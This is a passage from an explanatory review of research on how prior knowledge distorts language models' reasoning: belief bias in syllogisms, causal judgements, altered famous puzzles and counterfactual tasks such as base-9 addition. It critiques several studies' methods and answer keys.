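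Some of the labels were also wrong. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 errors that their system made on the training items and found that the label was wrong in 10 of them. One argument had the premises that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion that no bird can fly. Its label was "invalid", although the conclusion follows. The organisers seem to have corrected such mistakes in the test set.

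### Belief bias or a habit of saying "incorrect"

Poddar and colleagues compared belief bias across 14 models in late 2025. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one replaced the meaningful words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", one swapped the order of the premises, and one did both. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" otherwise. They defined belief bias as accuracy on items where validity and believability agree, minus accuracy on items where they disagree. It was positive for 12 of the 14 models and averaged 10.8 points.

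Half of the 160 items contain nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of those items as unbelievable. Their totals imply that the 82 congruent items include 64 invalid arguments, while the 78 incongruent items include 58 valid ones. A model that always answered "incorrect" would be right on 78% of the congruent items and 26% of the incongruent ones, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored the arguments.

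The last column of the table gives the gap each model would show if believability had no influence, calculated from the model's accuracy on valid and on invalid arguments. The other figures come from Poddar and colleagues.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted (%) | Congruent accuracy (%) | Incongruent accuracy (%) | Reported bias (points) | Bias expected without any effect of belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
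| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.2 | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 42.8 | 86.3 | 58.3 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.5 | 95.0 | 82.5 | +12.5 | +2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 | +7.9 | +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.1 | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | −25 |

Most of the largest reported bias comes from a small Llama model that rejected nearly every argument. Believability probably influenced Gemma, even though its negative gap suggests the opposite of belief bias, because it accepted so many arguments that the gap should have been even more negative. Across all 14 models, the average bias falls from 10.8 points to about 4 after accounting for these tendencies to accept or reject arguments. This may underestimate the bias for ordinary content, because half of the test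 uses nonsense words, which are neither believable nor unbelievable.

The results for the strongest models need no such correction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B all scored at least 99% overall and had a bias below 2 points. Together with Gemini 3 Flash's result on the SemEval test, this suggests that good recent models have largely overcome belief bias on short syllogisms in English. These results are weaker evidence about longer arguments, in which a model has to find the relevant premises itself. When SemEval added irrelevant premises, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell to 95.8% and its content effect rose to 5.0.

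### Causal judgements

Everyday reasoning often involves judging how likely something is, rather than whether it must be true, as in a syllogism. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested such judgements with stories in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, such as rain and a street-cleaning lorry each making a road wet. They put 11 questions about these stories to more than 20 models and compared the answers with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment.

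The stories do not say how common or how powerful the causes are, so no single probability is correct. But the structure of the story still constrains the answers. If the road is wet and we learn that the lorry has passed, rain becomes less likely, because the lorry already accounts for the water. Psychologists call this explaining away. And if we know nothing about the road, hearing about the lorry should not change our estimate of rain at all. Dettki and colleagues measured both:

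- explaining away = P(rain | wet, no lorry) − P(rain | wet, lorry)
- dependence between causes = |P(rain | lorry) − P(rain | no lorry)|

People explained away only weakly, by about 0.1, and let one cause influence their estimate of the other. Most models explained away much more strongly and treated the causes as independent, so they did not reproduce these two human biases even though they learn from text that people wrote.

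To see whether the answers depended on familiar content, the researchers created eight conditions by varying three things. The stories used either real variables from economics, sociology and the weather or random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". They also either included or left out irrelevant sentences. Finally, the researchers asked for either a number straight away or a chain of thought first.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in nearly the same way in all eight conditions. The reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, varied much more when it answered directly, but a chain of thought made it far more consistent. Smaller and older models were generally more sensitive to changes between conditions. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and a chain of thought largely restored it.

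Dettki and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to each model's answers, in which every cause that is present gets its own chance to produce the effect:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. With b = 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, the effect has a probability of 10% with no cause present, 82% with one and 96% with both. The average strength minus b, here 0.7, indicates how far a person or model treats the stated causes as the only ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1, and most models scored higher than people.

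These results are less relevant than the syllogism results to whether models put prior knowledge above the given facts. Random strings remove familiar content without contradicting what a model knows, so the experiment can show only that a model depends on familiar content. The researchers also didn't test people on the random strings or with the irrelevant text, so we can't say whether these changes affect Gemini 2.5 Pro less than they would affect a person.

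It is also unclear whether the models' close adherence to the stated causes is a strength. The prompts gave no instructions on whether to consider causes outside the story. People seem to have assumed that such causes exist, as they usually do in life. Dettki and colleagues warn that the models' approach could fail where uncertainty is unavoidable.

### Whether a content effect is always an error

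A person might ask whether "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals" imply that whales walk. They may want to know if the argument is valid, but perhaps more often they want to know if they should accept the conclusion. Whales don't walk, which is a good reason to reject the premise that all mammals do. A model that answers "no" is therefore wrong about validity but gives sensible advice to someone deciding whether to accept the conclusion.

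This defence mainly excuses people who reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Accepting the argument about roses is much less justified, because its premises give little reason to think that roses are flowers, even though they are. Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people had a stronger tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions than to reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, and Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern.

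The case for everyday standards is stronger when people and logicians judge an argument's form differently, not just its content. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested seven models on 200 arguments that follow ten patterns. Some of the patterns are acceptable in everyday reasoning but invalid in standard logic. For example, if someone tells you that you may have cake or fruit, you would naturally conclude that you may have cake. This does not follow in the standard logic of permission, where "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if only fruit is allowed. Other patterns are valid in standard logic but sound wrong. If you are obliged to tell the truth, you can infer that you are obliged to tell the truth or lie. Because 2 + 2 is not 5, you can also infer that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside.

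Reasoning models were nearly perfect when formal and everyday standards agreed. When the standards differed, the models mostly followed formal logic, and on arguments like the one about the blue car they almost never gave the everyday answer. Asking models without reasoning training to write a chain of thought often brought them closer to everyday judgement, in some cases closer than reasoning models built on the same base. Training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and science may therefore reduce content effects but also make models treat ordinary questions as exercises in logic.

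Ozeki and colleagues rightly distinguish this from bias caused by content. The inference about cake is acceptable whether or not you like cake, and would be just as acceptable with soup and salad. Their results show that "follows" has more than one reasonable meaning, but not that a conclusion's truth should count in favour of the argument for it. The everyday labels are based on examples from logic, philosophy and linguistics, and the researchers have not yet checked them against many people's judgements.

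A test can state which standard it uses, as SemEval and Poddar and colleagues both did. A model that then lets believability influence its answer has made an error. Researchers also have to keep to the stated question when they interpret the answers. Poddar and colleagues asked the models only about validity, yet they also compared the answers with the believability labels and concluded from an agreement of about 52% that the best models struggle to judge plausibility. But a model that judged validity perfectly would match the believability labels on exactly the 82 congruent items out of 160, or 51%.

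The reply is mostly convincing, and nearly all the models Ozeki and colleagues tested, including those without reasoning training, used strict formal logic almost every time when told to. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and changed less.

But "valid" can be ambiguous. In Aristotle's logic, which SemEval adopted, "all A are B" implies that some A are B, but in modern logic it does not, because there may be no A. Kartáč and colleagues attribute 6 of their system's 10 errors on the test set to differences between kinds of logic. The wording of a premise can also be ambiguous. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flower is a plant or only that some flowers are not.

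Models follow instructions to use formal logic better than instructions to use everyday standards. Ozeki and colleagues scored each model on arguments where the two standards give different answers, from −1 for always giving the everyday answer to +1 for always giving the formal one. When told to judge as people naturally would, every model moved towards the everyday answers, but none went much below −0.65, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near 0. Asking the models to work out which standard suited the argument had little consistent effect. Models have to work this out in most conversations, because people ask whether something follows without saying which standard they mean.

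## Altered versions of well-known problems

Belief bias involves general knowledge, such as whether whales walk. A model may also have learned the complete solution to a famous puzzle, which is more specific knowledge. To test whether that solution overrides the given facts, researchers give models a puzzle they can solve and a slightly edited version with a different answer, then check whether the models repeat the old answer or method on the edited version.

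Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, built 215 such pairs in Chinese, 158 in text and 57 with images. In one pair, two cars start from cities 300 kilometres apart, at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour. If they drive towards each other, they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, got this version wrong.

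### How far accuracy falls

To build the RoR-Bench benchmark, 17 annotators collected brain teasers and children's reasoning puzzles from the internet and edited each one. The altered puzzle had to require a different approach from the original, so changing a speed from 30 to 60 was not enough. It also had to stay close to the original wording and have only one reasonable answer.

Yan and colleagues gave the text pairs to 23 models, five times each, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Accuracy fell by 52 percentage points on average. It dropped from 86.1% to 29.9% for o1 and from 86.5% to 22.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a quarter of the altered puzzles with or without extended reasoning.

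A fifth of the altered text puzzles (32 of 158) have no solution, and models rarely identified these as unsolvable. o1 was right on 13.8% of them and DeepSeek-R1 on 3.1%. These failures may come from a general expectation that puzzles have answers rather than from memory of a particular solution. But they explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy, because excluding the unsolvable puzzles raises accuracy on the altered puzzles to about 34% for o1 and 28% for DeepSeek-R1.

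On the image pairs, many of which use famous optical illusions, the average drop was 35 points. GPT-4.5 fell from 91.2% to 17.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 63.2% to 38.2%. Yan and colleagues noticed that the OpenAI models with the largest drops often named the illusion in their answers, while the Claude models usually did not. Recognising a famous picture seems to have helped models answer the original question but made them worse at answering the altered one.

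In 2026, Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models on the riddles described earlier, such as the one about the cowboy whose horse is called Friday. They asked each model each of the 60 questions ten times, requesting one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The last column of the table shows the share of the original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word.

| Model | Original riddles correct (%) | Altered riddles correct (%) | Originals recalled almost word for word (%) |
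|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the least. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. The scoring was lenient about this. In the models' version of the cowboy riddle, where the original day is Sunday, an answer that called the horse Sunday still counted as correct if it had the cowboy leave on a Monday.

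Models were more likely to get the altered version of a riddle wrong if they had memorised the original. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the original riddles, and one solved 34.6% of the altered versions while the other solved 86.0%, so knowing the original answer evidently does not force a model to give it.

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and ran the others on default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's defaults allowed some hidden reasoning, that could explain part of its lead. The study's figures also may not hold for models released since July 2026.

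The researchers gave 100 people six riddles each, three original and three altered. People showed the opposite pattern to the models, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. Their balanced accuracy was 65.5%, close to the models' 67.8%, so the difference would not show in an overall average.

This comparison does not show that people are better at resisting a memorised answer, because few of them had memorised one. The researchers dropped answers from people who already knew the riddle, only 8 of 600. Someone who has never heard the original riddle, in which the horse is called Friday, has no memorised answer to set aside when the cowboy leaves on Monday. A fairer test would use people who know the originals by heart.

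### The same logic in a different story

A model may also get an altered puzzle wrong because it cannot solve the new problem, whatever it remembers of the old one. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tried to separate these explanations. They edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious, then retold 64 of the simplified puzzles as different stories with the same logic.

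One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each such meeting changes the three counts by −1, −1 and +2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons ended up one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so the difference between those two counts must have started as a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

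The altered version starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. If each purple one meets a yellow one, all the chameleons are maroon after 15 meetings. The retold version starts with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "no" to the altered chameleon puzzle after a long argument about remainders. The reasoning model o1 correctly answered "yes", so a test that checks only final answers would count its response as a success. But o1 also used the old method and missed the simple pairing. It showed only that the remainders do not rule out an all-maroon island, which does not prove that one is possible.

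Human graders checked the answers to all 97 pairs. Accuracy fell on the altered puzzles, from 79.4% to 17.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 86.7% to 59.8% for o1, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3. The graders found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers to altered puzzles, and 22 of those 32 answers were almost exactly the original solution.

The next table gives the accuracy of six of the nine models that Malek and colleagues tested on the 64 puzzles that also have a retold version.

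| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Altered and retold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better when the simplified puzzle was retold as a new story, by between 5 percentage points (o3) and 19 (GPT-4o). This suggests that the familiar wording does harm, but the way the researchers chose the items exaggerates the effect. They told annotators to keep editing a puzzle until large models got it wrong. For the retold versions, they had o1 and a Gemini model write drafts and kept a draft only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. This favoured hard altered puzzles and easy retold ones. The gap for o3 is also only about three of the 64 puzzles.

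Retelling the puzzles helped o1 less than the graders' findings would suggest. They found traces of the original puzzles in most of its errors on altered versions, but o1 still missed 41% of the retold puzzles. One possible reason is that a model can recognise a puzzle by its structure as well as its wording. For example, it might still recall the solution to the chameleon puzzle when the chameleons are replaced by football fans who switch to a third team.

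### When reasoning models do worse

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances both to notice a changed fact and to return to a familiar method. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term "reasoning rigidity" for a model's tendency to fall back on a familiar solution even after it has understood the problem's conditions.

They made 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed five variants of each of 220 competition mathematics problems (90 from the AIME, an American contest, and 130 from the hardest level of MATH-500). Of these 1,100 variants, 84 remained after checks by o4-mini and a human expert. The puzzles are variations on ten well-known ideas. In one, a gardener has to measure exactly 3 gallons of water and has a 3-gallon jug.

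The table compares accuracy without and with reasoning. In most rows, both figures come from the same model. In the DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 rows, the second figure comes from a separate reasoning model built on the first model.

| Model | AIME variants, without / with (%) | MATH-500 variants, without / with (%) | Puzzles, without / with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 / 29.6 | 47.1 / 30.6 | 67.7 / 37.2 |
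| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 / 20.8 | 53.5 / 23.3 | 64.5 / 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 45.6 / 39.7 | 47.0 / 38.0 | 54.0 / 50.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 / 46.7 | 36.0 / 32.0 | 73.3 / 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 / 46.1 | 49.8 / 48.0 | 65.9 / 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 45.8 / 42.5 | 40.9 / 34.8 | 30.2 / 38.4 |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in nearly every comparison, but by very different amounts. The two Qwen3 models lost between 13 and 31 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy on the puzzles, and QwQ-32B scored higher on them than the model it was built from.

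Jang and colleagues prefer a score that counts only the runs in which a model understood the conditions. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and u is 1 for a run that shows understanding and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σ(c × u) / Σu

On this score, QwQ-32B no longer leads on the puzzles but trails slightly, 39.1% against 40.9%. But the measure of understanding is crude. GPT-4o-mini checked whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs of each run resembled a step in the correct solution. A model could understand a condition without writing such a step that early.

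Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. Of six sample mathematics problems in the paper's appendix, three are faulty:

- One asks for every real x, other than 1, for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for different numbers from 1 to 9 and a to f are consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.
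- A third asks for the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

Mistakes like these could produce the reported pattern even if the models were not rigid. A model that reasons more carefully is more likely to find the true answer, and the grading would mark that answer wrong. The puzzles are better evidence because they need hardly any calculation, and the Qwen3 models lost 27 and 30 points on them. However, the 80 items are built on ten ideas, so they are not independent tests.

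Jang and colleagues also measured when the old method takes over. They split each chain of thought into paragraphs and used a second model to turn each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They did the same for the solutions to the original and altered problems. The cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how similar the texts are. What they call the contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that resemble the original solution more than the altered one:

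contamination ratio = (number of paragraphs with cos(paragraph, original) > cos(paragraph, altered)) / (total number of paragraphs)

Among the runs that showed understanding, accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40%, then fell sharply. A model can apparently touch on the old method and still recover. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on, with the model following the old solution more and more closely.

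### The charity objection

A model that gives the old answer may have taken the altered puzzle for a misquotation. As a defence of the models, this argument has four premises:

1. Most people who type something close to a famous puzzle mean the famous puzzle.
2. The change in wording is one that people could easily make by accident.
3. A helpful reply answers the question that the writer meant.
4. The model gives the old answer because it takes the change for a mistake.

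If all four are true, the old answer is a reasonable guess about what the writer wanted.

Most people plausibly mean the famous version, since altered puzzles are rare outside tests. Whether the change could be an accident depends on the change, as the calculation for the surgeon riddle showed. In Chinese, the phrases for cars approaching each other and cars driving apart differ by one character, so someone could easily write one for the other by mistake. Many altered riddles also keep the closing question "How is this possible?", which suggests there is something to explain. A reader could reasonably take that as a sign of a trick, though the people in the riddle experiment mostly did not.

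A helpful reply can answer the question the writer probably meant and also mention the other reading. But the prompt in the riddle experiment required one definitive answer, which left little room for this.

The last premise is about why models give the old answer. Two of the findings above fit an unthinking override, but they fit equally well if the model assumes that the user misquoted the puzzle. Such a model would also do better on a retold puzzle, because it no longer looks like a misquotation. And a model that has memorized a riddle has more reason to suspect a misquotation when the wording differs.

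The models' written reasoning is more informative, though it may not reveal everything that led to an answer. The charity explanation is more likely if the reasoning mentions the difference and treats it as a mistake, and less likely if the reasoning misreports the text or includes the new fact but doesn't use it.

Some of the models' reasoning supports the charity explanation. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often treat an unusual condition as a typing or translation error, a pattern they call input distrust. One prompt stated explicitly that the question was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. This fits the fourth premise, since the model did suspect a mistake, but it misread the writer's intention, because nobody types such a denial by accident.

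An answer from o1 is harder to classify. The original puzzle describes Linda as someone who cares about social justice and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and a feminist. The right answer is "bank teller", because two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Malek and colleagues added the statement that Linda is active in the feminist movement and made the second option simply that she is active in the movement. That option is now certain, but o1 still chose "bank teller". It described the question as a version of a well-known problem and set out the "classic form", so it may have detected a difference, but it never mentioned that the options had changed or that it was answering the older question.

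Two other transcripts are clearer evidence against a charitable reading. In an altered riddle, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, which makes five ducks. The answer to the original riddle is three, and o1 kept that answer by claiming that the chicken was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken". It had noticed the new word but, instead of treating it as a mistake, made up a story to fit the old answer.

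The other puzzle is to find how many crossings four people with supplies need to get across a river. They weigh 290 kilograms in total, and the altered boat can carry 300 kilograms instead of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the weights correctly and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kilograms. It answered five crossings, but the altered puzzle needs one and the original needs nine. Its plan also includes a load of 170 kilograms, which would exceed the original limit. If the model had treated the new limit as a misquotation, it should at least have solved the original puzzle.

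Researchers can also test the fourth premise by ruling out a mistake in the prompt. Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average drop in accuracy shrank only from 52.0 to 46.9 points, although o1 gained 11 points on the altered puzzles. In a separate test, they placed the original puzzle and its solution before the altered one, which made it unlikely that the altered puzzle was a misquotation. Nine leading models still gained only about 5 points on average. However, seeing the old solution may have made the models more likely to copy it, so this result is less conclusive.

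For Qwen3-32B, suspicion that the problem contains a mistake seems to matter more. Jang and colleagues tried three hints that the problem contained no errors, and the best one raised the model's accuracy on the AIME variants from 29.6% to 42.7%, about the level it reached without reasoning. But such a hint may help just by making the model read more carefully, so the gain is an uncertain measure of how often it had suspected a mistake. None of the four research teams directly tested whether models give the original answers less often when the change is harder to mistake for an error.

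## Changed rules and invented entities

Researchers can also change a rule that governs a whole type of task, such as the number base used for addition. Few of the resulting problems are variants of famous ones, so a model is unlikely to have memorized their solutions. The prompt also states the new rule, so the model has little reason to take the change for a mistake.

### The same task in a different world

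*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output in a world w. The world is the set of conditions under which someone does the task, and the default world is the set of conditions that hold in most examples in the training text. A counterfactual test keeps the function the same but changes the world.

For addition, the world includes the number base. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so the numeral 10 stands for nine. The same input then has two correct outputs:

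- in base 10, f(27, 62) = 89
- in base 9, f(27, 62) = 100

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The 7 and the 2 make nine, which is written as 0 with 1 to carry. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, which gives another 0 and another 1 to carry. In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, and 81 is written as 100 in base 9. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, the default, and its answer includes the digit 9, which doesn't exist in base 9.

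Some sums have the same answer in both bases, so they don't expose this mistake. For example, 14 + 23 is 37 in both because nothing carries. Wu and colleagues left these sums out, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would score zero.

A model might also fail because it has not understood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues gave the models a much simpler task whose answer also depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9.

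### What the 2023 models did

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks in this way and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and PaLM 2. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to think step by step, except for writing programs, where it answered directly. A range shows the lowest and highest accuracy across several versions of the change.

| Task | Change | Default (%) | Changed (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
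|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 | 90–100 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing programs | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | – |
| Finding the main subject and verb | Different word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
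| Locating objects on a map | Compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing objects with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87–99 |
| Guitar chords | Strings tuned differently | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Ukulele chords | Strings tuned differently | 20.4 | 2.8–16.7 | 100 |
| Recalling notes of famous tunes | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
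| Completing a set in the card game SET | A new rule for one attribute | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on every changed task. Its chess accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level expected from guessing, although it could always state where the knights and bishops now stood. Relative to the default scores, accuracy dropped least in grammar and logic. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model can solve a changed logic problem by first restoring the familiar version. If headphones have replaced dogs, for example, it can change them back to dogs, solve the problem and return the answer.

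All four models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well the leading models of 2026 perform. Researchers still use the same kind of test, however. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) describes 472 mathematics problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote under altered rules. One such rule is that addition comes before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14.

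*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares addition and multiplication in base 7 with the same tasks in base 10, at ten lengths. The prompt states the carry rule, and each model tries every problem 32 times. The correct answer to 5 + 6 in base 7 is 14, and the ordinary answer, 11, counts as wrong. Repeated attempts help distinguish a model that follows the new rule half the time from one that never follows it, which is a different problem.

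### From a lower score to recitation

A model that had learned addition as a general procedure should add about as well in base 9 as in base 10. GPT-4 did far worse in base 9, so it seems to have learned something that works only in base 10, and in that sense it recited more than it reasoned. This argument holds only if the two versions need the same reasoning, the model has understood the new rule, and the new version is no harder in itself.

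GPT-4 mostly passed the comprehension checks, but the check for addition was easier than its score suggests. It asked for the number that follows a given one. Half of the 200 items ended in the highest digit of the base, such as 18 in base 9, and half ended in 0. The number after 20 is 21 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored base 9 would still get half of the items right. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM 2 scored 53.5%, about what one would expect from such a model. Their scores of under 1% on the base-9 sums are therefore poor evidence of how they reason with a rule they understand.

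GPT-4 scored 90% on this check, so it must have answered at least 80% of the items ending in 8 correctly. A two-digit sum has at most two carries, so if GPT-4 had handled each carry correctly 80% of the time, it would have solved at least 64% of the sums. It solved only 38.6%. This rough estimate suggests that misunderstanding the base was not GPT-4's only problem.

In work on letter strings, researchers disagree about whether the two versions need the same reasoning. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested GPT-3 on problems like this one: if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. They concluded that language models could solve such analogies about as well as people.

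Damian Hodel and Jevin West answered with *Response* (2023). They used a made-up alphabet and increased the step from one letter to two, and the models did worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found lower accuracy with reordered alphabets. Both pairs of critics took these results as a sign that the earlier success depended on resemblance to the training data.

One of the made-up alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then z t n j becomes z t n r, because the last letter moves one place along this alphabet in both cases. If the last letter moves two places instead, x y l k becomes x y l b and z t n j becomes z t n q.

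The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new alphabet adds a second task. A model has to count to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. The researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up the positions of letters. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than 196 human participants, but with code its performance did not differ significantly from theirs.

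The explanation is plausible, but the two versions differed in more than the ability to count. The researchers prompted plain GPT-4 to answer without explanation, while the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought, which may account for some of the gain. They also tested the version with code on only 120 problems, so they could have missed a modest difference between it and people.

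A simple comprehension check can't settle the matter either. One check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) has the model name the letter that follows a given letter in the new alphabet. A model can do this and still lose its place in a problem with several sequences.

If Webb and colleagues are right, prior knowledge still explains part of GPT-4's success on the ordinary problems, since it had memorised the normal alphabet and had to work out the new one. But it had memorised only the order of the letters, which is much less than the solutions to the analogies. A lower score on the changed version shows that some step depends on familiar material, but not which one.

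The difficulty of the new version is harder to establish, and Wu and colleagues concede that there may be no objective measure of it. Base 11 requires an extra digit symbol, while sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But if difficulty simply rose or fell with the base, either base 9 or base 11 should be easier than base 10, and GPT-4 did much worse in both.

The model could have converted the numbers to base 10, added them and converted the result back, which takes more steps and allows more mistakes. A musician may similarly recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on such a conversion may itself show dependence on the default version of the task. This seems right, but a model that converts the numbers is reasoning rather than reciting, even if it makes a mistake when converting the result back.

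Comparing the unusual bases with one another gives better evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. It did best in base 16 even though that base has the most digits to keep track of. Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to how often the bases appear in training text.

They also found that performance on the default and changed versions usually rose and fell together. Models that did better on a default task tended to do better on its changed version, and longer sums were harder for GPT-4 in every base:

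| Length of the numbers | Base 10 (%) | Base 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Three digits | 87.1 | 32.2 |
| Four digits | 83.4 | 14.6 |

Wu and colleagues infer that some of the reasoning carries over between worlds, and that reasoning and reciting can coexist. The correlation across models is fairly weak support for this, because a stronger model may have both memorised more and learned to reason better. The addition results are stronger evidence. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, and it must have had some procedure for adding, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and it can hardly have memorised the answers to most of them.

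GPT-4 could also adapt that procedure. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. A model that recited base-10 answers would have scored zero, so even the lower figure required some use of the new rule. "Reciting" is therefore misleading if it suggests a store of finished answers. Wu and colleagues' results fit better with a procedure that GPT-4 had practised under the usual rules and could apply only unreliably under changed ones.

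### Familiar documents with invented details

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by changing only the names and numbers, so that the model has no new rule to understand and the steps to the answer stay the same. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced every person, place, organisation, date and quantity in 100 documents with an invented one of the same type. Most of the documents were the opening sections of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo programme.

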